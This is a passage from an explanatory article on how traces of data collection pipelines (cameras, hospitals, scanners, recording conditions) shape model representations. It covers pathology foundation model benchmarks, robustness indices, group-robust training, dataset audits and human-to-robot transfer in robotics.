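Robustness studies usually compare the first two rows. A uniform shift adds the same distance to every candidate, so it doesn't change their order. The order can change only when the shift affects right and wrong answers differently.

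The results fit this explanation. Accuracy was typically only slightly lower than in the first set-up when no training images matched the test image or when a random selection did. For some models, it changed much more when only images from the correct class matched, or only images from the wrong classes. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Image-text models were the most sensitive and self-supervised models the least.

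The two extreme set-ups need a separate training set for every test image, so an ordinary dataset can't put all its images in that position at once, but it can put some of them there. In the depression app, a depressed person who records in the campus booth with the controls would be in that position.

To test for traces of cameras, the researchers made 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, a model had to rank its partner above all other candidates. Some models did this almost perfectly when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the partner. Every model did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. A near-perfect score could then fall below 0.85, meaning that the model ranked a wrong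 picture first more than 15% of the time.

This experiment applies the "recorded differently" test to objects instead of people. The subject stayed the same, so differences in what people photograph can't explain the errors. The result is good evidence that a camera trace can change predictions, although the researchers arranged the candidates to bring out the effect.

### Where camera traces come from

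Self-supervised training often changes the colours and sharpness of images at random, which makes fine technical details less useful for learning. Ramos and colleagues tested whether this explains the difference between the types of model. They trained a CLIP-style model on captioned photographs, with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. The changes made processing settings much harder to read and greatly reduced their influence on the predicted class. Camera settings also became harder to read, but the effect was smaller and inconsistent.

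The researchers still don't claim to have found the definitive cause. SigLIP, another image-text model, retains less information about compression than some others, even though its training does not use such heavy changes. The researchers could not settle the question by retraining the leading models, because retraining is expensive and developers often keep their training data private.

In a follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether the traces come from links between technical details and content. They assigned each ImageNet class its own compression setting and varied how many of its images used that setting. When compression was unrelated to class, a probe could barely read the compression setting from the trained network. As the link grew stronger, compression became easier to read, and so did resizing and the camera's manufacturer, which the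 researchers had not manipulated. The network's accuracy rose on test images with the same link and fell on ordinary ones when the link was strong, as expected from a shortcut.

Ordinary image collections also contain links between camera settings and topic. In a large set of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained models on three subsets of 6.4 million images, in which this link was strong, natural or weak. The strong link consistently made the camera interfere more with matching photographs, and the weak link tended to make it interfere less. The strength of the link had a less clear effect on how well a probe could recover the camera settings, so a probe alone would have been a poor measure of the interference.

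### Hospitals in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has cut, stained and scanned. Each laboratory does these steps differently, so its slides have a recognisable look. Pathology foundation models learn from small patches of such slides, and other developers then use the models' representations to detect tumours or predict how a disease will progress.

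de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, evaluated ten of these models on patches from a public cancer archive. They chose five cancer types and five medical centres. Not every centre had every type, which left 20 combinations. For each one, the researchers took ten slides and ten patches per slide, or 2,000 patches in total.

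Across the ten foundation models, a linear probe identified the medical centre for 93.2% to 99.3% of patches, compared with 69% to 83% for the cancer type. Identifying the cancer may be harder, because some patches probably contain too little information to do so. The paper doesn't mention keeping patches from the same slide together when splitting the data. If some slides had patches in both the training and test data, a probe could identify the centre partly by recognising the slide, much as Yeh and colleagues' speech model could recognise speakers.

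To measure what organises a representation, de Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index:

*R* = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

They count the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch and add up the counts before dividing. Suppose one patch has ten neighbours:

| Cancer type | Centre | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | 5 |
| same | different | 1 |
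| different | same | 3 |
| different | different | 1 |

Six neighbours share the patch's cancer type and eight share its centre, so *R* is 6/8, or 0.75. In this dataset, a random neighbour would share the patch's cancer type about 21% of the time and its centre equally often. An *R* below 1 therefore means the centre influences the neighbourhood more than the cancer type does.

Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, with an index of 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and UNI2-h and the original Virchow both scored 0.93. The centre could be identified at least as accurately from Virchow2 (95.7%) as from Virchow (93.2%). Virchow2 still encoded the centre, but cancer type had more influence on its distances.

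To test whether the centre affected predictions, the researchers classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its neighbours and examined the mistakes. They included only breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of the neighbours whose cancer type matched the wrong prediction would come from the patch's own centre. The proportion was higher for every model. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre more than 95% of the time.

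This strongly suggests that the centre contributed to those mistakes, but it doesn't show how many answers would change if another laboratory processed the same tissue. Logistic regression, which can learn to ignore parts of a representation, also did worse on patches that neighbour voting often misclassified because of the centre. The centre may have caused errors in both methods, or those patches may have been hard to classify.

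### A larger benchmark and a different index

PathoROB, a larger public benchmark, grew out of this work. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, developed it with partners including the pathology company Aignostics. According to BIFOLD, the benchmark has four datasets with about 100,000 patches, covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Probes could identify the hospital from the representations of 20 models with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier that had associated a hospital with healthy tissue labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal with high confidence.

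PathoROB also has a "robustness index", but defines it differently. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give the formula as

*RI* = *SO* / (*SO* + *OS*)

where *SO* counts neighbours with the same biology from another hospital, and *OS* counts neighbours with other biology from the same hospital. The index ignores neighbours that share both or neither. In the example with ten neighbours, *SO* is 1 and *OS* is 3, so the index is 0.25 instead of 0.75. It runs from 0 to 1, and the two influences balance at 0.5 instead of 1. A score of 0.8 is therefore fairly good on PathoROB but poor on the earlier index. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the 20 models in the PathoROB study scored between 0.463 and 0.877.

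Grisi and colleagues' own tests show how much readability and organisation can differ. They used 20,400 patches of lymph-node tissue from Camelyon, one of PathoROB's sources. With all 20 pathology models, they could identify a patch's hospital from its neighbours with at least 91% balanced accuracy, but the robustness index ranged from 0.009 to 0.842. CONCH and Hibou-L both scored about 97% at separating tumours from healthy tissue, but CONCH had an index of 0.66 and Hibou-L had one of 0.01.

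The index has weaknesses, too. On Camelyon, fewer than half of the patches had even one *SO* or *OS* neighbour among their 11 nearest, and the index ignores the rest. Grisi and colleagues propose a margin that covers every patch:

*M* = (*d*_OS − *d*_SO) / (*d*_OS + *d*_SO)

Here *d*_OS and *d*_SO are the average distances to the five nearest neighbours of each kind. A positive margin means that similar tissue from other hospitals is closer than different tissue from the same hospital. Virchow2 had a median margin of 0.20, so for a typical patch, the different tissue was 1.5 times as far away as the similar tissue. The margin was still zero or negative for 13% of Virchow2's patches and 99% of Hibou-L's.

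They also tested whether these distances affect predictions. They trained probes on data in which hospital and tissue type were increasingly related, and measured how much accuracy the probes lost. Models with larger margins lost less, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 on hospitals present in training and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones. As in the two-number example, the same skewed training set reduced accuracy more when the hospital had more influence on distances.

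### Skin cancer in two Spanish hospitals

In *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025) tested eight models on 621 slides covering six types of skin tumour. All eight scored below 1 on de Jong and colleagues' index, ranging from 0.58 to 0.84.

This apparent replication relies on a dividing line of 1, which is not a natural one in this dataset. With only two hospitals, two random slides come from the same hospital 51% of the time but share a tumour type only 20% of the time, so a representation with random neighbours would score about 0.40. KEEP, the model with the highest index, barely grouped slides by hospital. It scored 0.03 on a second measure, where 0 means that the hospitals overlap and 1 means that they form separate clusters. PLIP scored 0.69 on that measure, so the study does confirm that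 some representations group slides by hospital. Meseguer and colleagues can't separate the effect of the hospital from that of the scanner, because the Valencia hospital used one scanner and the Granada hospital used another.

The effect on predictions depended on how the researchers used the representation. One method compared each slide with the average slide of every tumour type, while the other learned which patches and features were useful.

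| Model | Grouping by hospital | Accuracy, comparison with averages | Accuracy, learned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 0.03 | 72.9% | 81.8% |
| GPFM | 0.62 | 62.1% | 80.9% |

GPFM was much less accurate than KEEP with the simple comparison, but almost as accurate once a classifier had learned from labelled slides. The classifier's training slides came from both hospitals, so the result doesn't show how accurate it would be at a third. Across all eight models, stronger grouping by hospital correlated with lower accuracy for both methods, but with so few models neither correlation would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

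### Harmless traces, different patients and larger models

A detectable trace of the camera or hospital may not harm a model's performance. In *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, most models scored near the maximum on detecting colorectal tumours, even on sources left out of training. According to the study, however, the task is so easy that it can hardly distinguish robust models from fragile ones. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* varied the staining and scanning of soft-tissue tumours and found encouraging robustness in several foundation models, particularly when training included a few slides with varied stains.

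These results are compatible with the failures above, because a trace causes more errors when it correlates with the label in the training data, as it did in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia X-rays. Foundation model developers usually can't know whether a later user will train on such data, so a trace that is harmless in one product may cause errors in another.

Hospitals also treat different patients, so some of the features that identify a hospital may reflect real biological differences. De Jong and colleagues accept this and argue that it makes the problem harder, because if cancer risk differs between hospitals, removing everything that identifies a hospital may also remove medically useful information.

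Several experiments suggest that equipment accounts for at least part of the trace. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes a study that scanned identical tissue sections on several devices and found pronounced scanner-specific structure in the representations. Differences between patients could not have caused this structure, because every device scanned the same tissue. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) also found scanner bias in a dataset that covered several scanners.

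*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports how Phikon-v2 grouped patches from the five Dutch hospitals in the Camelyon data. Patches from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed one cluster, while the other two hospitals, each with a different scanner, formed separate clusters. The grouping partly matched the hospital but did not match the presence of cancer at all. Differences between patients would not obviously produce this pattern, though the hospitals may also have stained the tissue differently. Fine-tuning removed most of the grouping by hospital, which would be surprising if that grouping were inseparable from the biology.

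Larger and more varied training sets may be reducing the problem. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best on PathoROB, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.692 between training data size and robustness. But *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) summarizes earlier evaluations as showing that models encode the hospital and scanner more prominently than biology, however much data they were trained on. That claim is too broad to fit Grisi and colleagues' results on Camelyon, where 13 of the 20 models had a positive median margin. The hospital was still easy to identify from all of them, though, so scale seems to reduce the hospital's influence on distances more than it removes information about the hospital.

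Models of different sizes also differ in other ways. Virchow2 learned from 3.1 million slides, but Meseguer and colleagues note that 85% came from one institution, so a wide range of hospitals can't alone explain its robustness. CONCH matched Virchow2's median margin on Camelyon after training on far fewer images. Phikon-v2 scored lower than its predecessor, Phikon, in de Jong and colleagues' test (0.74 compared with 0.84). A version of DINOv2 trained on ordinary photographs had a higher robustness index on Camelyon than 12 of the 20 pathology models, but it was worse than all of them at recognising tumours.

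Training with text also has different effects in the two fields. Image-text models were the most sensitive to camera traces in photographs, but BIFOLD counts them among the most robust in pathology. This may be because the topics of web captions are linked to camera settings, while captions for tissue images mostly describe biology that many hospitals share. Nobody has tested this directly, and PLIP, which was trained on image-text pairs from Twitter, grouped skin-cancer slides by hospital more strongly than the other models did.

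## What reduces the problem, in collection and in training

A team can break the link between a pipeline trace and the label while collecting the data or, during training, discourage the model from using the trace. Starting with collection makes sense because several training methods fail if nobody recorded the examples they need.

### Breaking the link during collection

The most direct measure is to record every class at every source, which breaks the link between source and label. If half of the speakers in each room are patients, the hum, the echo and the microphone no longer help predict the diagnosis. This works without the team knowing which of these cues a network could detect.

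Partial overlap between datasets also helps. Suppose two robot laboratories each have four tasks and four camera angles. On the 0-to-1 scale that Xing and colleagues use, the relationship between angle and task has a strength of 0.33 if the laboratories share no tasks or angles, 0.18 if they share two tasks, and 0.10 if they also share two angles. Xing and colleagues recommend varying conditions independently within each dataset and repeating the most important ones across datasets. They also report that carefully chosen edits to existing recordings can reduce shortcut learning.

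Random order breaks the link between the label and anything that changes over time, such as the drift in the EEG recordings or in annotators' standards. Eckman and colleagues point out that random order is incompatible with active learning, where an algorithm picks the items the model would learn most from and so determines their order.

Keeping individual judgements makes soft labels possible, and assigning items at random breaks the link between an annotator's habits and the topic. Eckman and colleagues suggest also keeping data about the labelling process, such as the time spent on each screen, which can reveal annotators who click through without reading. They also warn about showing annotators a suggested label to confirm or correct. This saves time, but annotators may trust the suggestion too much, and an older model's mistakes then become part of the new labels. A team could hide the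 suggestions for a random share of items and compare the results.

Keeping raw signals and source metadata lets a team find a link later, though it doesn't break the link by itself. *The Principles of Data-Centric AI* (Jarrahi, Memariani and Guha, 2022) recommends datasheets that document why and how a dataset was collected. For the depression app, each recording would also need its own entry listing the room, device, date and software version. Anna would have to agree to this, since a date and a room may be enough to identify her.

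Some projects instead record selectively to save money. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) proposes that cars select what to record while driving, because most driving is repetitive and storing all of it is expensive. Some of the proposed rules compare new data with what the dataset already contains, which could improve the dataset's balance. But a car that records only hard braking would leave a model with few ordinary scenes for comparison. Storing a small random sample of everything else would preserve some ordinary scenes.

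Holding out whole sources for testing shows how much a model's score depended on a link, but doesn't break the link either. The test can't show this dependence if the same shortcut also works at the new source, as DeGrave and colleagues warned could happen with patients' sex. A team that keeps adjusting its model after seeing the score at the third clinic is tuning the model to that clinic, so the team needs a fourth clinic for the final test.

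### More records or more sources

Suppose the app is right for 80% of recordings on average across all clinics, but its accuracy varies between clinics with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Each recording is either right or wrong, which gives a standard deviation of 40 points within a clinic (√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4). If the team tests *n* recordings, spread evenly over *m* randomly chosen clinics, the expected squared error of its accuracy estimate is

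*E*² = 4²/*m* + 40²/*n*

| Clinics | Recordings | Squared error from clinics | Squared error from recordings | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 8.00 | 0.16 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.8 points |

With two clinics, even an unlimited number of recordings would leave an error of 2.8 points. At the invented project's prices ($5,000 per group and place, plus $50 per recording), testing both groups would cost $520,000 for the larger test with two clinics and $150,000 for the smaller test with ten. For a fixed budget, the best number of recordings per clinic is (40/4) × √(10,000/50), or about 141.

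The same formula applies to averages in training data, such as how fast depressed people speak, but it doesn't directly predict a trained model's error. It also assumes that the clinics are a random sample of those that will use the app, and a team with only two clinics can hardly estimate how much clinics vary.

Experiments on robots also suggest that variety can matter more than volume. Li, Prakash and colleagues trained a robot policy on robot recordings plus videos of people using their hands (*What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, 2026). The robot succeeded in 41.5% of trials with 28 hours of video of people cooking in varied surroundings, 19.4% with 145 hours of laboratory video from the EgoDex dataset, and 12.0% with no human video. The researchers credit the variety of scenes, although the two video collections also differ in how naturally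 people moved.

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared EgoDex with a similar amount of human video from several sources. Models whose human video came only from EgoDex made errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large when predicting a robot's wrist position. The researchers note that the robot training also differed, so the variety of the videos may not explain the whole gap. Mansour and Heckel found a much smaller benefit from mixing text corpora.

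### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can score well while failing almost everyone in a small group. Group-robust training divides the data into groups, usually by label and trace, and tries to reduce the error in the worst one. In the depression app, where the hum matches the label 90% of the time and intonation 80%, there are four groups:

| Group | Share of recordings | Accuracy, following the hum | Accuracy, following intonation |
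|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed, hum | 45% | 100% | 80% |
| Depressed, no hum | 5% | 0% | 80% |
| Not depressed, hum | 5% | 0% | 80% |
| Not depressed, no hum | 45% | 100% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 80% |

Ordinary training prefers the hum because of the last row, while group-robust training prefers intonation because its lowest accuracy is 80% instead of zero.

The best-known method, GroupDRO, gives more weight to groups with higher errors as training proceeds. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second model. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the representation and retrains only the final layer, using data in which the groups are equally common.

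Invariance methods are meant to make the model's answer depend only on what stays the same across sources. Invariant risk minimisation searches for a representation on which the same final classifier is best at every source. Adversarial training penalises a representation if a second network can use it to identify the source. Other methods edit the input, for example by putting a bird in front of a new background, and train the model to give the same answer. The random colour changes weakened camera traces in a similar way.

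All of these methods need some information besides the inputs and labels. A method can detect that the relation between the hum and the label is unstable if they match 90% of the time at one pair of sites and 60% at another, but not if they match 90% of the time everywhere. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites a proof that two causal models can fit the same training data but differ in which cue is stable.

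Alavi also compared the group-robust methods using the same image network, optimiser and stopping rule. The table gives accuracy in the worst group. The misleading cue is gender in the third test and the background in the other four. The second test also has another misleading cue, an object next to the car.

| Test | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds and land birds | 74.1% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 92.2% |
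| Types of car | 20.0% | 80.5% | 71.2% | 86.9% |
| Blond hair | 44.8% | 87.6% | 49.8% | 89.9% |
| Dog breeds, one background each | 55.1% | 80.1% | 53.7% | 71.9% |
| Dog breeds, several backgrounds | 34.1% | 40.2% | 26.6% | 44.1% |

GroupDRO and DFR helped in every test, but neither consistently beat the other. JTT did slightly worse than ordinary training on one of the dog tests and clearly worse on the other. In the last test, even the best of these methods was wrong more than half the time in the worst group.

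Methods also differ in how much group information they need. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classes GroupDRO as needing group labels for training, and JTT and DFR as needing them for validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tuned every method in the same way and notes that all of them used group information to choose the final model, including some designed to train without it. A hospital that never recorded which scanner it used would find it hard to choose a model this way.

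Extra weight also can't help a group with no members. In another experiment, Alavi added four artificial shortcuts to 8,000 pictures of cats and dogs, each matching the label 95% of the time. On average, all four shortcuts would point to the wrong label in 0.05 pictures (8,000 × 0.05⁴). Accuracy in the worst group was 0.2% with JTT, 34.4% with GroupDRO and 43.6% with DFR. It rose to 70.9% with training on versions of the pictures in which all four shortcuts were random, as they would be with good collection.

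### When removing one trace makes another worse

The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that removing a known shortcut can lead a model to exploit others, including unnoticed ones. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi explains it with the same addition of log-odds that describes the hum and intonation.

Suppose a software update changed the recording volume midway through the depression project. The volume now matches the label 85% of the time, independently of the hum, and so contributes ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. The table shows the total evidence for the correct label when intonation points to that label. A negative number means the model gets the label wrong.

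| Traces that match the label | Neither trace removed | Volume removed | Hum removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hum and volume | +5.32 | +3.58 | +3.12 | +1.39 |
| Volume only | +0.92 | −0.81 | +3.12 | +1.39 |
| Hum only | +1.85 | +3.58 | −0.35 | +1.39 |
| Neither | −2.55 | −0.81 | −0.35 | +1.39 |

Removing the volume trace causes new errors for people whose hum is misleading, because the volume had helped intonation outweigh the hum. Removing the hum causes the same problem for people whose volume is misleading. The worst group still gets closer to the right answer with each removal, and removing both fixes all four groups.

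Alavi found this pattern in bird photographs where both the background and a watermark predicted the type of bird. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% in the group where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% in the group where only the background was misleading. But randomising the background raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, randomising the watermark raised it to 85.8%, and randomising both raised it to 98.2%.

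Edits like these are easy when researchers have built the pictures from separate parts. When generative AI made the edits, only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. Faulty edits can also lower accuracy. In an experiment that randomised only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when researchers pasted the wrong type of bird into 5% of the training images and left the labels unchanged. For an X-ray, an edit that changes the hospital but not the disease would be much harder to make or check.

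### Fine-tuning ten pathology models

Filiot and colleagues avoid this editing problem by changing the foundation model itself. In July 2026, they reported fine-tuning ten pathology models, without diagnostic labels, to make them less sensitive to differences in scanning and staining. Other laboratories can't repeat the procedure because the paper doesn't disclose the training objective or the fine-tuning data. They can test two of the resulting models, which Waiv, the researchers' employer, has released.

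The robustness index on the PathoROB benchmark rose for all ten models, and the average went from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.81 and Prov-GigaPath from 0.62 to 0.89. Phikon, the predecessor of Phikon-v2, improved less, from 0.48 to 0.63, and had the lowest score of the ten after fine-tuning.

The researchers also clustered Phikon-v2's representations of lymph-node tissue and measured how closely the clusters matched the source hospital and, separately, the presence of cancer. They used the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means the match expected by chance.

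| Clusters compared with | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Presence of cancer | 0.00 | 0.67 |

None of the five hospitals had contributed data to the fine-tuning, so the change carried over to new sources. But the change is in how the representation is organised, and a probe might still identify the hospital from it.

A test of another model, H-Optimus-0, is similar to recording the same people in another way. Given an image of a piece of tissue, the model had to find images of the same piece from other scanners among many similar images. Its average precision, which measures how highly it ranked the right images, rose from 0.91 to 0.99.

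Removing information about the hospital could also have removed information about disease, so Filiot and colleagues ran three further benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting gene activity (correlation, higher is better) | 0.398 | 0.411 | 9 of 10 |
| Tests on small image patches (sum of ranks, lower is better) | 62 | 49 | 8 of 10 |
| Tests on whole slides (average score, higher is better) | 54.9 | 56.6 | 10 of 10 |

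The paper reports a combined improvement of 43%, but that figure is based on ranks, which can change a lot when scores change little. About 60% of the improvement in the patch ranks came from one of six tests, which measured resistance to images deliberately altered to fool the model. In the test closest to ordinary use, where a linear classifier uses the representation, average accuracy hardly changed, from 83.2% to 83.3%. The fine-tuning therefore made the models more robust with little or no loss of performance, but the evidence that it made them better at recognising disease is modest. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness index doesn't directly measure how well a tool for a specific task would work at a new hospital.

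### Searching for traces before training

Most of these measures require a team to know which traces to look for. *Data AUDIT* (2023) introduced a way to screen medical image datasets before training a diagnostic model. It gives each recorded attribute, such as the scanner or the patient's sex, two scores. Utility measures how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability measures how well a network can recognise the attribute from the image. An attribute that scores high on both is a candidate shortcut. The method found nearly imperceptible marks that the researchers had added to images, and they also applied it to a popular skin lesion dataset.

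*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) extends this approach to other kinds of medical data with a method called G-AUDIT. To use the same dataset for a new diagnosis, researchers can keep the predictions of each attribute and recalculate only the scores with the new labels.

In the depression app, the hum would have a utility of 0.53 bits and be easy to detect. In the British cough study, the recruitment programme had a utility of about 0.77 bits, out of a possible 0.94, which would have been a clear warning. But an audit can't show whether a suspicious attribute comes from the pipeline. Flat intonation, which the team wants the model to use, would also score high on both measures. An audit also can't score an attribute that nobody recorded.

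A trained model's mistakes can help find such attributes. Alavi had an AI system describe the images a model found difficult and those it classified correctly and confidently, then suggest how the two groups differed. The system identified the background and the watermark in the bird photographs, although in one run it found the watermark only after the background had been dealt with.

It then tested each suggestion by editing images and measuring how much the model's output changed. At first this test also confirmed 10 of 30 dummy edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. The false alarms disappeared once Alavi compared each real edit with a dummy edit of the same kind.

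### Whether diverse pretraining makes the problem disappear

A model trained on enough varied data might also learn by itself what different sources have in common. Robotics is a hard test of this, because human hands and robot arms look and move very differently. Some of that difference is physical and not caused by the collection pipeline, but a model can still use it to tell the sources apart.

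*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour. Researchers at the robotics company Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech pretrained models on robot data of increasing variety. They then trained each model further on robot recordings, with or without 14 hours of human video. The human video showed something that the robot recordings for those tasks did not, such as a new home or sorting eggs by colour.

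With little or no robot pretraining, adding human video didn't help. The benefit appeared when the pretraining covered at least 75% of the available variety, and it grew when the researchers added other types of robot. With the full pretraining, the robot's results improved on all four tasks:

| Task | Without human video | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | 25% | 50% |
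| Clearing a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | 57% | 78% |

A two-dimensional map of the representations showed human and robot examples in separate regions without pretraining, and they mixed more as the pretraining data became more varied. This suggests that the representations became less organised by source, although such maps can distort distances. The human videos were also unusually similar to robot data, because people repeated each task, kept their hands in view and wore cameras on their wrists. In a separate comparison on the table task, data from the target robot was still much more useful than human video, scoring 65% compared with 25%.

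Yuan and colleagues measured the separation between human and robot representations by dividing the distance between the two groups' averages by the spread within each group. As they increased the human video up to about 1,850 hours, this ratio fell in a model that predicts only actions, but it didn't fall consistently in one that also predicts future video frames. The researchers suspect that predicting video favors representations that retain whether the video shows a hand or a robot. More data therefore doesn't guarantee that human and robot representations converge, because the training objective matters too.

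Both models nevertheless predicted the robot's wrist position more accurately, with errors on recordings from a real robot falling by 20.2% and 18.8%. A model can thus benefit from human video even if it distinguishes humans from robots. Predictions of wrist rotation and finger position did not consistently improve. Success in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the first model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the second, but each figure comes from 240 trials, so these increases could be due to chance.

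Forcing a model to treat its data sources alike can hurt its performance. In the experiments with cooking videos, Li and colleagues' policy succeeded in 41.5% of trials with separate components for processing human and robot movements, but in only 17.5% when those components were shared. The researchers argue that a person and a robot looking at the same object often do different things with it, so a model needs information about which one it is predicting. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy called X-VLA that receives a learned code for the dataset and robot behind each example. Such a model uses the source explicitly, but a new source won't have a code yet.

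Other recent work suggests that how data are combined matters. *SALA* (2026) explicitly aligned human and robot movements and found that errors in predicting robot actions kept falling as human video was added, up to 2,678 hours. *AtomEgo* (2026) warns that simply mixing data from incompatible bodies and action formats can make a policy worse.

Xing and colleagues found shortcuts in Open X-Embodiment despite its more than a million episodes, making it the clearest counterexample to relying on size alone. This need not contradict the results from Physical Intelligence. Kareer and colleagues measured variety by the number of combinations of scene and task. Seeing the same task in many scenes weakens the link between task and scene, whereas adding another laboratory with its own task and furniture can strengthen that link.

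Even a well-pretrained model can learn a shortcut from the data used to fine-tune it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes conflicting evidence on whether the robustness gained in pretraining survives fine-tuning. For the depression app, varied pretraining might make intonation easier to extract and the hum less prominent. But if the hum matches the diagnosis in 90% of the team's own recordings, predicting the diagnosis from the hum will still be the most accurate rule for those recordings.
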